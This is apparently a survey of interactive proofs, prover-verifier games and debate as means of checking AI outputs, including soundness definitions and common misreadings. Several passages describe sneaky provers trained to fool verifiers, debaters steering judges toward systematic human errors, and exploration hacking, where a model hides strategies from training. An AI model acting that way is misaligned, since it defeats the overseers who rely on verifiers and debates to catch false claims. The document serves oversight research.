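Guy Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, shows that one-way functions are enough to build such arguments for computations with limited memory. For a computation of T steps, the number of rounds is polynomial in log T, and the honest prover's time is polynomial in T and the security parameter κ. Earlier cryptographic arguments with an efficient prover and a verifier whose work grows polynomially in log T needed at least collision resistance,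 a stronger assumption.

| Protocol | What it covers | What soundness assumes | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum | Computations with little memory | Nothing | Grows with T^σ, for any chosen σ > 0 |
| Rothblum | Computations with S bits of memory | One-way functions | (S + n) · (polynomial in log T and κ) |
| Kilian | Any NP statement | Collision-resistant hash functions | Polynomial in n, log T and κ |
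| Kilian with Fiat–Shamir | Any NP statement, with no interaction | A hash function that behaves like a random oracle | Polynomial in n, log T and κ |

When T is a trillion steps and σ = 0.1, the factor T^σ in the first row is only about 16, but a small σ requires many rounds.

The new protocol's soundness weakens as the computation gets longer. If inverting the one-way function takes a program of size λ(κ), the protocol is sound against cheating provers of size λ(κ) divided by a polynomial in the running time T. If that polynomial were T² and T were 2⁴⁰, a function that resists attacks of size 2²⁰⁰ would protect only against provers of size 2¹²⁰, so the verifier has to choose κ based on the length of the computation. If the computation uses about as much memory as time, the protocol saves the verifier no work.

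### What the AI results of 2026 change

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm decides 3-SAT with n variables, and even counts the solutions, in about

2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n))

steps for some constant C, according to Computational Complexity. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, also counts solutions without using randomness. Both results have proofs in Lean, though OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound.

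The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Even if C were 1, the factor that multiplies n would be 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's actual parameters that the published version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do anything else. Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that no version of it will ever beat the solvers people use in practice.

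Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this problem is hard" remain correct after the refutation, but they no longer give a reason to believe that the problem is hard. As *Computational Complexity* points out, the problem may still be hard.

| Result | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of sum-check, IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP | Nothing unproved | Unchanged |
| AM doesn't contain coNP | The polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse | Unchanged |
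| Soundness of Kilian's protocol | A collision-resistant hash function | Unchanged, but depends on the function |
| Finding t mutual friends among n users takes at least n^(ct) steps | The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses this support |
| Comparing all pairs in certain lists of n vectors takes nearly n² steps | The strong version of the hypothesis | Loses this support |
| No PCP for 3-SAT lets the verifier read just one symbol from a small alphabet | The hypothesis for randomized algorithms | Loses this support |

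The fourth row is the conjecture that made the doubly-efficient proof about groups of friends look worthwhile. If someone finds a much faster algorithm for the problem, the proof will save the verifier less time, but it will be as sound as before. The bound on its soundness error depends on how many roots a polynomial can have, which a faster algorithm wouldn't change.

The limit on short statistical proofs still holds in its most important form. The hypothesis ruled out public-coin proofs for 3-SAT in which the prover sends far fewer than n bits, and without it, whether such proofs exist is an open question again. But proofs of (log n)² bits for all of NP would still imply algorithms far faster than OpenAI's.

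Inverting a function on κ bits amounts to solving a 3-SAT formula with about one variable per logic gate. The refutation therefore implies that an attacker can invert any function with a constant number of gates per input bit in 2^(o(κ)) steps, where o(κ) stands for anything that grows more slowly than κ. This result is theoretical and breaks no hash function in use. A preprint of 28 October by Akshima, Bacho and colleagues, which Guan and colleagues cite, builds on the refutation to find discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in subexponential time. Many SNARGs assume that this problem is hard. "Subexponential" describes how the running time grows as keys get longer, so the preprint's result doesn't by itself threaten keys of today's length.

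Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and attack a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't name the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. One of those standards is a signature scheme built only from hash functions, which suggests that the weaknesses are not in hash functions. But that scheme doesn't rely on collision resistance and Kilian's protocol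 does, so this is only indirect evidence that the protocol is unaffected.

P versus NP remains open. If a fast algorithm showed that P = NP, a prover could use it to find hash collisions, since checking a collision is easy. The verifier could also decide NP statements alone and would have less need of a prover. But Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't prove cryptographic arguments secure, because it would only show that some problem in NP is hard on some inputs, while a hash function has to be hard to attack for nearly every random choice of h.

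### Which kind suits an AI prover?

An AI prover's speed is less of a worry than the possibility that it finds a shortcut to collisions. At 10²¹ hashes per second, 2¹²⁸ attempts would take about ten billion years, and a developer can measure how much hardware a model has. But nobody has proved that finding collisions is infeasible. The main evidence that it is infeasible is that skilled people have tried and failed, and this evidence is weakest against a prover that is better at breaking codes than they are. A break might also go unnoticed, because the verifier can't distinguish a forged opening from a real one.

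For this reason, Guan and colleagues doubt that it is prudent to rely on cryptographic assumptions when overseeing AI, and their rewinding protocol needs none. The events of 2026 support their caution. When a developer doesn't know what a model can do, statistical soundness is the better choice if a protocol offers it without too much overhead.

Statistical soundness isn't always available. A single-prover proof with an almost-linear-time verifier can't handle computations that need a lot of memory, and rewinding requires control of everything the prover can write to. A developer who has to use a cryptographic argument can still reduce the risk. An interactive protocol gives the prover one attempt at a time and avoids the problems of Fiat–Shamir. Any attack must also succeed while the protocol is running, so a prover that finds a collision next year can't use it to change a verdict reached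 today. With a non-interactive proof, somebody who later breaks the underlying hash function can forge new proofs and backdate them. A protocol that needs only one-way functions may also remain secure after a discovery that breaks protocols based on collision resistance.

Statistical soundness also requires truly random coins. A verifier that uses a pseudorandom generator has only computational soundness, even if its protocol is proven statistically sound, because a powerful enough prover can predict the generator's output. The verifier can avoid this by drawing every challenge directly from a physical source of randomness. Sum-check needs few random bits, about 6,100 for 100 rounds in a field of size 2⁶¹.

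## How machine-learning papers on provers and verifiers change the definitions

The classical definition starts from a verifier V that someone has written down and analysed. Its completeness bound c and soundness bound s hold for every input x, and the soundness bound also holds for every prover.

In the machine-learning papers, at least one party is a neural network, and training can only reward behaviour on sampled examples. Some papers therefore replace "for every x" with an average over a dataset, and some replace "every prover" with the provers that appeared during training. Whether a paper trains the verifier largely determines which condition it relaxes.

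### Training both sides

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained both parties. The verifier network earns reward for the right yes-or-no answer. The prover network earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is right. The prover sends a single message, like an NP witness. Let f(x) be the right answer, with 1 for yes, and let v(x, p(x)) be the verifier's answer after it reads prover p's message. The goal is a verifier v such that:

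- Completeness: for some prover p and every x, v(x, p(x)) = f(x).
- Soundness: for every prover p and every x, if v(x, p(x)) = 1, then f(x) = 1.

These are the classical conditions with c = 1 and s = 0, except that p ranges only over the strategies available to the prover. In machine-learning terms, some prover gives the verifier perfect recall, and no prover can make its precision less than perfect.

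Anil and colleagues then asked which games have such verifiers as their equilibria. They compared eight versions, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see x. If the verifier sees x before it commits, it can commit to the constant answer f(x) without learning to check anything. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. But if the verifier commits first and x comes later, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The classical definition uses the same order, in which V is fixed first and the adversary knows its program.

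It is hard to confirm that training has reached such an equilibrium, so Anil and colleagues stress-tested the result. They froze the verifier and then either kept training the prover against it or optimised the messages directly. In one task, the verifier had to recognise the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image, but could see only the part it chose to look at on the prover's advice. It rejected 99% of false claims even against directly optimised messages, while a verifier trained with a cooperative prover rejected none. (The tables label these figures "precision", but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero, so they must be the share of false claims rejected.) Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may still be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

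### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, used provers to show what a classifier's decision is based on. Arthur, the verifier, is a neural network that classifies an image from a few of its pixels. Merlin chooses pixels to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana chooses pixels to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told who chose the pixels, and he may answer "don't know". Arthur is trained, and so are Merlin and Morgana when they are networks rather than search algorithms.

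Morgana's role is to stop Arthur and Merlin from agreeing on a code. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always classify the picture correctly, although neither feature indicates the class. Morgana can make this code fail by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, which he would then classify as an island.

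With two classes, the conditions must hold for random images x from each class:

- Completeness: Pr[Arthur names the right class from Merlin's pixels] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: Pr[Arthur names the wrong class from Morgana's pixels] ≤ ε_s.

Here the probabilities are over images instead of the verifier's coins, and soundness concerns one particular Morgana, whereas in the class MA no message from any prover may fool Arthur too often. The provers are also weaker because they can only reveal parts of the real image.

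In return, anyone can estimate both error rates on a test set and use them to bound how informative Merlin's features are. The measure is average precision: take the feature that Merlin shows for a random image, and ask how often other images with that feature belong to the same class. If the two classes are equally common and Morgana is as good at finding features as Merlin, the average precision is at least

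1 − ε_c − κ·ε_s/(1 − ε_c + κ·ε_s).

The number κ measures how concentrated a set of features can be in a few images of one class while being spread across many images of the other. Morgana can exploit the concentrated features only in those few images, so ε_s can be small even if the features are uninformative. With both error rates at 5%, the bound is 90% for κ = 1 but only 71% for κ = 6. Wäldchen and colleagues can't currently confirm that κ is small for a given dataset, so they assume it is. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from raw features to encodings of concepts and restates the guarantees.

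### Solutions that a smaller model can check

By 2024 the players were language models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked at OpenAI on a side effect of training. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems, its solutions became harder for people to check. They therefore trained a large prover together with a smaller verifier, both from the GPT-4 family. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". If π(x) is a prover's solution to problem x, the ideal conditions are:

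- Completeness: for every x, the helpful prover's solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ from the same model family and every x, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness now also requires the prover to solve the problem. Soundness need only hold against one family of models, just as in a cryptographic argument it need only hold against provers with limited computing power. However, the cryptographic limit is based on a problem that people have tried hard to solve, while the limit to a model family has no comparable support. For their experiments, Kirchner and colleagues relaxed both conditions further, requiring only that the helpful prover usually be right and convincing and that the verifier withstand a limited set of attacks.

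Each round of training starts with a new verifier, which learns to tell earlier provers' correct solutions from their incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning then rewards the prover for convincing this verifier with correct solutions when the prover's role is helpful, and with incorrect ones when its role is sneaky. This training requires problems with known answers.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them with three different reward rules. Verifiers with 1% of the prover's pretraining compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps in every round after the first. Two of the three attacks still succeeded against verifiers with 0.1% until round 4. The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions,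 eventually matching their results for the model before training. The helpful prover solved more problems than that earlier model but fewer than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the problem-solver unchanged and training a separate, helpful translator to turn its solutions into checkable proofs. A sneaky translator is given the right answer so that it can try to prove a wrong one. The paper proves that the game is in a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when the helpful translator is faithful to the solver and the protocol is complete and sound. Like the theorem of Anil and colleagues, this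 result describes the equilibria but doesn't show that training reaches one.

### Learning a classical proof system

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, leave the classical conditions almost unchanged. They write c as 1 − ε_c and s as ε_s, require ε_c + ε_s < 1, and require soundness to hold against every prover in a chosen set of strategies. They change the verifier, which learns from labelled examples how to question the prover over several rounds.

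The verifier's loss is its worst error rate on any true claim plus its worst error rate on any false claim. The prover's objective is to lower the verifier's error rate on true claims and raise it on false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier leading. They also show that the earlier equivalence by Anil and colleagues can fail without its restrictions on the players' strategies.

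The theorem requires the worst-case loss over all inputs, but a dataset contains only some of them. Low average loss in training implies low worst-case loss only if the problem is regular enough. In their experiments, Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training methods than those they had analysed.

In their larger experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. For each programming problem, they took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning. A verifier that could question one or two provers was about 11% more accurate on new programs than a verifier trained alone. To approximate the worst case, they repeated the test on each program ten times and counted the programs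 on which the verifier was wrong every time, and the version with two provers did best.

Part of the 11% may be due to a weak baseline. The original procedure kept only conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate. They warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

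### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained only the prover. Their verifier V is an ordinary program with proven soundness. The model receives a question x drawn from a distribution μ, gives an answer y, and then has to convince V that y equals the right answer F(x).

| | Classical proof system | Self-proving model |
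|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For every x, Prᵣ[V accepts F(x) after talking to the honest prover] = 1 | For random x from μ, Pr[V accepts the model's answer after talking to the model] ≥ β |
| Soundness | For every x, every wrong y and every prover P\*, Prᵣ[V accepts y after talking to P\*] ≤ s | Unchanged |

Chen and colleagues call the relaxed condition distributional completeness. The condition also implies accuracy. V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model must answer at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly. If β = 96% and s = 1%, that fraction is 95%.

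Take the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one of the paper's examples. The model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof it sends two whole numbers, 1 and −1, known as Bézout coefficients. The verifier checks that

1·212 + (−1)·159 = 53,

and that 53 divides both 212 (4·53) and 159 (3·53). Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. Since 53 is itself a common divisor, it is the greatest.

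No wrong answer can pass, so the verifier's soundness error is zero regardless of how the model was trained, how large it is or whether it is deceptive. The answer 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The answer 1 divides both numbers, but no coefficients can produce it, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

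Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

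After training on answers and proofs, the model gave correct answers that it couldn't prove for 38.5% of pairs. Reinforcement learning roughly halved this share, but the run took more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding the steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training data was faster and worked better. The model also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed, so it didn't merely copy the algorithm.

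Training a model on proofs requires conversations that the verifier accepts. If the proof system is doubly efficient, developers can run the honest prover to produce them. Otherwise, they can sometimes choose a proof first and construct a question to match, but the model may then learn quirks of how the questions were constructed.

### What each choice gives up

A self-proving model with imperfect completeness sometimes fails to prove a right answer. This makes it less useful but no less safe, because the user sees the rejection and can try again or use another method. A learned verifier can accept a false claim, and the user can't tell that acceptance from a correct one. Its robustness is measured only against particular attacks, so it needs to be measured again when the prover gets stronger. The divisor verifier doesn't need this because its soundness doesn't depend on the prover's strength.

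A fixed verifier narrows the range of tasks, because someone must define the right answer precisely enough to prove V sound. This is possible for common divisors but not for whether a summary is fair. In the experiments by Amit and colleagues, each task also needs its own model. The paper, published at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common method, as an implementation of its own training method. The soundness guarantee carries over only if the reward comes from a sound verifier that users can also run on new questions, which rules out an answer key because it covers only questions with known answers.

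Keeping the verifier fixed is not enough either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a frozen language model as the verifier, which may reject good arguments or miss flaws when a topic is near the limit of its competence. The paper therefore claims no formal soundness and instead tests whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Human verifiers raise a similar problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that its authors' earlier guarantees assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds, and correlated human mistakes break the independence assumption.

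*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) also keeps a proven verifier, as the graph tests in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* do, but it concerns statistical claims about a model rather than single answers. The honest prover only has to run evaluations, so the model's owner can produce the proof without training the model to do so.

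In the table below, "average" means over a dataset or distribution of inputs.

| Paper | Verifier | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Learned | Proved at equilibrium, measured after training | Worst-case in the definition, average in tests |
| Wäldchen and colleagues | Learned | Measured against one Morgana | Average |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Learned | Measured against a few kinds of attack | Worst-case in the definition, average in tests |
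| Hammond and Adam-Day | Learned | Proved at equilibrium, measured after training | Worst-case in the definition, average in tests |
| Amit and colleagues | Fixed program | Proved for every input and every prover | Average |
| *Trust but Verify* | Frozen language model | Measured | Average |

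## Common misreadings of soundness, completeness and error bounds

Completeness and soundness error are easy to mistake for other quantities. Some of these mistakes are documented. Readers have taken results about complexity classes literally, and papers have used "precision" and "soundness" for other quantities. The mistakes about base rates, repetition, measured failure rates, training and accumulated error are inferred from what the definitions leave out. The documented cases are individual slips and disputes, so they don't show how common any mistake is.

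### Is an accepted claim probably true?

Soundness error limits the probability that the verifier accepts a claim if the claim is false. Readers may mistake it for a limit on the probability that an accepted claim is false. If a protocol with completeness 2/3 and soundness error 1/3 accepts a claim, the probability that the claim is false could be higher than 1/3, depending on what share of all claims are true.

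Take 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are true. If the verifier accepts each true claim with probability 2/3 and each false one with probability 1/3, it accepts about 667 true claims and 3,000 false ones. Only about 18% of the accepted claims are true. In general, if a share p of claims is true, an accepted claim is true with probability at least

c·p/(c·p + s·(1 − p)).

Running the protocol 249 times reduces the soundness error to at most one in a million. If 10% of claims are true, at most about nine in a million accepted claims are then false. But if only one claim in ten million is true, up to 91% of accepted claims could still be false. A prover that chooses its own claims controls what fraction of them are true. If it makes only false claims, every claim the verifier accepts is false, however small the soundness error is.

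The formula gives a lower bound, and the true value can be much higher. A common randomized test for primes lets a composite number pass a round with probability at most 1/4. About one in 693 random thousand-bit numbers is prime, so the formula guarantees only that at least about 0.6% of the numbers that pass one round are prime. In fact nearly all of them are, because most composite numbers are much easier to catch than the worst ones, which an adversary would pick.

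### Precision, recall and logic

Readers trained in machine learning may look for precision and recall in the two conditions. For the same 10,000 claims, the quantities compare as follows:

| Quantity | Value here | Counterpart in a proof system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of true claims that the verifier accepts | 67% | Completeness, a lower bound for every true claim |
| False-positive rate: share of false claims that the verifier accepts | 33% | Soundness error, an upper bound for every false claim and every prover |
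| Precision: share of accepted claims that are true | 18% | None, because it depends on the mix of claims |

The tables of Anil and colleagues use "precision" for what must be the share of false claims rejected. In this example, that share is 67%, while precision in the usual sense is 18%. "Soundness" is ambiguous too. In the Lean version of doubly-efficient debate, "soundness 3/5" is a probability of success, not of error.

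In logic, a proof system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it proves all of them. These definitions depend only on which written proofs exist, and involve no probabilities or prover. They match the definitions for interactive proofs when c = 1 and s = 0, as with NP witnesses. When s > 0, a sound interactive proof may sometimes accept a false claim. "Complete" has another meaning in "NP-complete", where it describes a problem rather than a proof system.

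### Judges who repeat their mistakes

Repeating a protocol reduces errors that come from the verifier's coins, because each run uses fresh coins, but it may not reduce a judge's mistakes, since the judge could make the same ones in every run.

Two judges can each be right 90% of the time but differ in whether repetition corrects their errors. If one errs at random, a majority of 249 of its verdicts on the same question is wrong with probability below 10⁻³⁴. A judge that is always wrong about the same 10% of questions is still wrong about all of them after 249 verdicts. Asking each question once can't distinguish the two judges. Asking again would show that the second judge is consistent, which can be mistaken for a strength, and only questions with known answers would reveal its errors.

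Using more judges doesn't necessarily help. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. If nine judges err independently 10% of the time, their majority errs only 0.09% of the time, but if they all share the same misconceptions, the majority still errs 10% of the time. AISI expects people to be closer to the second case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

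A low human error rate on ordinary questions gives little assurance about debate, because debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in 1,000. A debater who can steer towards any of a million such questions can choose among about 1,000 that people get wrong. The AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that trained debaters might concentrate the questions that remain at the end of a debate in exactly the small region where people are wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

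As a partial remedy, the AISI post proposes letting Bob overrule the judge's answers, but only on a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of wrong answers. A commenter objected that the answers relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Choosing ε is also difficult because many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. One suggestion in the discussion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, but this wouldn't base ε on how often people are wrong.

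### The MNIST experiment and what a failure rate measures

The 2018 debate paper includes an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge is an image classifier that is given only a few pixels. With six random pixels from the digit's strokes, it identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time.

One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both announce their digits, then take turns revealing pixels until the judge has six. They can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. The judge then picks the more likely of the two digits. Both debaters are search programs that can consult the judge freely and try 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar may try all nine false digits and wins the image if any of them succeeds. Even so, Irving and colleagues found that the honest debater won on 88.9% of the test images. With four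 pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

This is good evidence that honesty has an advantage in this game. But the remaining 11.1% is not a soundness error. It is an average over images, and a soundness bound has to hold for every image, including those on which the liar won. It also depends on how the liar plays:

| Rules for the liar, with six pixels | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|
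| Announces a digit; result averaged over three searches for each lie | 88.9% |
| Announces a digit; one search for each lie | 87.7% |
| Announces nothing and wins if the judge names any wrong digit | 74.4% |

The averaging matters because the search is noisy, and a liar who gets the best of nine results benefits from the noise. Announcing a digit matters more, because it stops the liar from changing its claim in response to the honest debater's pixels.

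The experiment also shows debaters finding a judge's weak spots. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were fairly spread out. In the debates, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that belong to the digit, so the honest debater couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

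Testing a verifier against particular provers can only give a lower bound on its soundness error, which is the worst case over all provers. If one prover gets a false claim accepted 5% of the time, the soundness error is at least 5%. If a prover fails in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 0.3%, but only for that prover and for claims drawn in the same way. Suppose a bug makes the verifier accept any message that starts with a particular string of 40 bits. A test with a million random messages would have about a one in a million chance of triggering the bug. A prover that knows the string succeeds every time, so the soundness error is 1.

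### Honest strategies that training may not find

A completeness theorem guarantees that an honest strategy exists, but training still has to find it. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. The smaller factor ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a very simple prover can establish which by printing both factors, so that the verifier can multiply them and check that they are prime. The prover's program fits on a page and needs almost no computation. But if training rewarded a model only for printing the right factors, the model would have to produce them before it received any reward, and a random guess at the smaller factor is right with probability about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

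Training can also fall short when the honest strategy is well known. Euclid's algorithm always finds a proof for a greatest common divisor, but the model that Amit and colleagues trained on answers and proofs found one only 60.3% of the time.

Theorems about debate do support training in one respect. In an appendix to the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate their result as a game in which the debater on the correct side has an efficient strategy with a higher expected payoff than the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. They present this as a justification for self-play. It shows that the reward favors the correct side, which is necessary for self-play to work but not sufficient. Irving and colleagues said in 2018 that they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should stably converge to optimal play.

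*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* separates three claims that a developer would have to show: efficient models exist that play the game nearly optimally, training has converged, and the point it converged to is nearly optimal. A theorem can establish the first, but the sketch has much weaker evidence for the other two. For example, a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of a game small enough to write out as a table, but debate is too large for that.

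The main risk the sketch discusses is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain good strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might hide a counterargument from people by never using it. Its results would then stop improving, just as they would at an equilibrium. The sketch proposes several ways to detect this, including training Bob further against a fixed Alice, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to rule it out reliably.

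### Small errors over many decisions

Even a soundness error as small as 0.001 allows a verifier to accept, on average, about 1,000 of a million false claims. If the verifier errs as often as the bound permits, it is practically certain to accept at least one.

To keep the chance of even one acceptance below 1%, the error per claim should be at most 10⁻⁸. When repetition works, this takes few extra rounds. The graph protocol needs ten rounds for an error below 0.001 and 27 for one below 10⁻⁸.

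Repeating the protocol doesn't help if the guarantee is an average over questions. The theorem about equilibria in prover–estimator debate limits the share of wrong answers to 5ε. With ε = 0.001, a million questions could produce nearly 5,000 wrong answers, and these could be the answers that matter most.

Whether such an error rate is acceptable depends on how much damage each mistake can do. The safety case sketch accepts a small error rate only for low-stakes uses, where a few bad decisions can't cause much harm before the developers retrain the system. If a mistake costs at most $100 and retraining happens after every 1,000 decisions, at most $100,000 is at risk between updates. If one mistake could be catastrophic, the average error rate is the wrong measure. The sketch also assumes that the system coordinates its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible, so the developer has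 to compare the number of errors with the number of bad actions needed to cause a disaster.

### Complexity classes and constants in practice

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" in the original debate paper. "Debate can answer any question in PSPACE" is therefore not a forecast of what trained systems will do, though it is easy to read as one.

Readers have still disagreed about how literally to take such results, as in the discussion under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. The post assumes that a human can solve every problem in P, and one commenter took this literally. Another replied that this leads to an absurd conclusion, because if people can solve everything in P and no physical machine can solve anything outside P, then no machine can solve a problem that people can't. The second commenter also pointed out that people can solve small cases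 of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Hubinger, who wrote the post, said it was reasonable to interpret the proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory.

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as inputs get longer, so they imply little about inputs of any particular length. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial and one that takes 1.01ⁿ steps is exponential, but on an input of 1,000 symbols the first takes 10³⁰ steps and the second about 21,000. The exponential algorithm remains faster up to inputs of about 9,000 symbols. Any fixed benchmark belongs to P, because a program could store all the answers.

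"O(1)" hides constants in the same way. In the 2023 debate protocol for judges who disagree, a constant number of queries can mean 20 million human judgments. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm. By Szeider's calculation, the published version of that algorithm just does an exhaustive search on any input that a computer could store.

### Overstatements in print

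The 2018 debate paper contains a small error of this kind. It describes #P, the class of counting problems, as strictly smaller than PSPACE, which nobody has proved. #P consists of functions that output numbers, so a fair comparison with PSPACE uses the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time machine can answer with the help of such counts. This class contains P and lies within PSPACE, so if P equalled PSPACE, all three would be the same. A proof that the class is strictly smaller than PSPACE would therefore also prove P ≠ PSPACE. Most theorists believe it is strictly smaller, and the paper's theorem about debate doesn't depend on it.

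A title can also overstate a theorem. Barnes found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* somewhat misleading. The July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps that title, although its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem "under certain stability assumptions". Those assumptions deserve a careful reading because the mistake in the original main theorem came from the definition of stability. The first version limited errors in each subclaim's probability given the results of the others, whereas the corrected version limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability.

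### Questions to ask about a stated guarantee

- Does the probability cover only the verifier's coins, or also the choice of question?
- Which cheating provers does the guarantee cover, and does anybody besides the verifier have to be honest?
- Did somebody prove the number, or measure it against particular provers?
- What happens if the judge makes the same mistake every time?
- Can anyone find and run the honest strategy, and has training ever produced it?
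- How many claims will the system judge, what share of them might be false, and how much harm could one accepted false claim do?
- What does the bound come to, with all its constants, for inputs of the size that matters?

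## Textbooks, lecture notes and courses

Anyone who wants to check a guarantee in a debate paper has to work through some proofs. Complexity theorists teach those proofs from textbooks that cover debate briefly or not at all. AI safety courses assign the debate papers, but most don't teach the theory behind them.

### What newcomers read

Evidence about what newcomers read is limited to citations, syllabuses and reading lists, which show what authors and teachers recommend but not what students finish or understand.

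Papers on debate cite textbooks for single facts. Irving and colleagues prove in two sentences that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, because they rely on Theorem 8.9 of Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, which shows that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. Chen and colleagues refer readers to chapter 3 of Justin Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* for how to turn a database into a low-degree polynomial. For further reading on debate, AISI recommends the safety case sketch and the prover–estimator paper, followed by earlier research papers, but no textbooks.

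Introductory AI safety courses go further in avoiding the theory. In *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, a unit of an online course, BlueDot Impact tells readers without a background in complexity theory that they can skip section 2.2 of the 2018 debate paper, which contains the PSPACE theorem. Another BlueDot unit, *Scalable oversight*, assigns the paper as one of four readings that should take 100 minutes in total. None of its sixteen optional readings is a complexity text.

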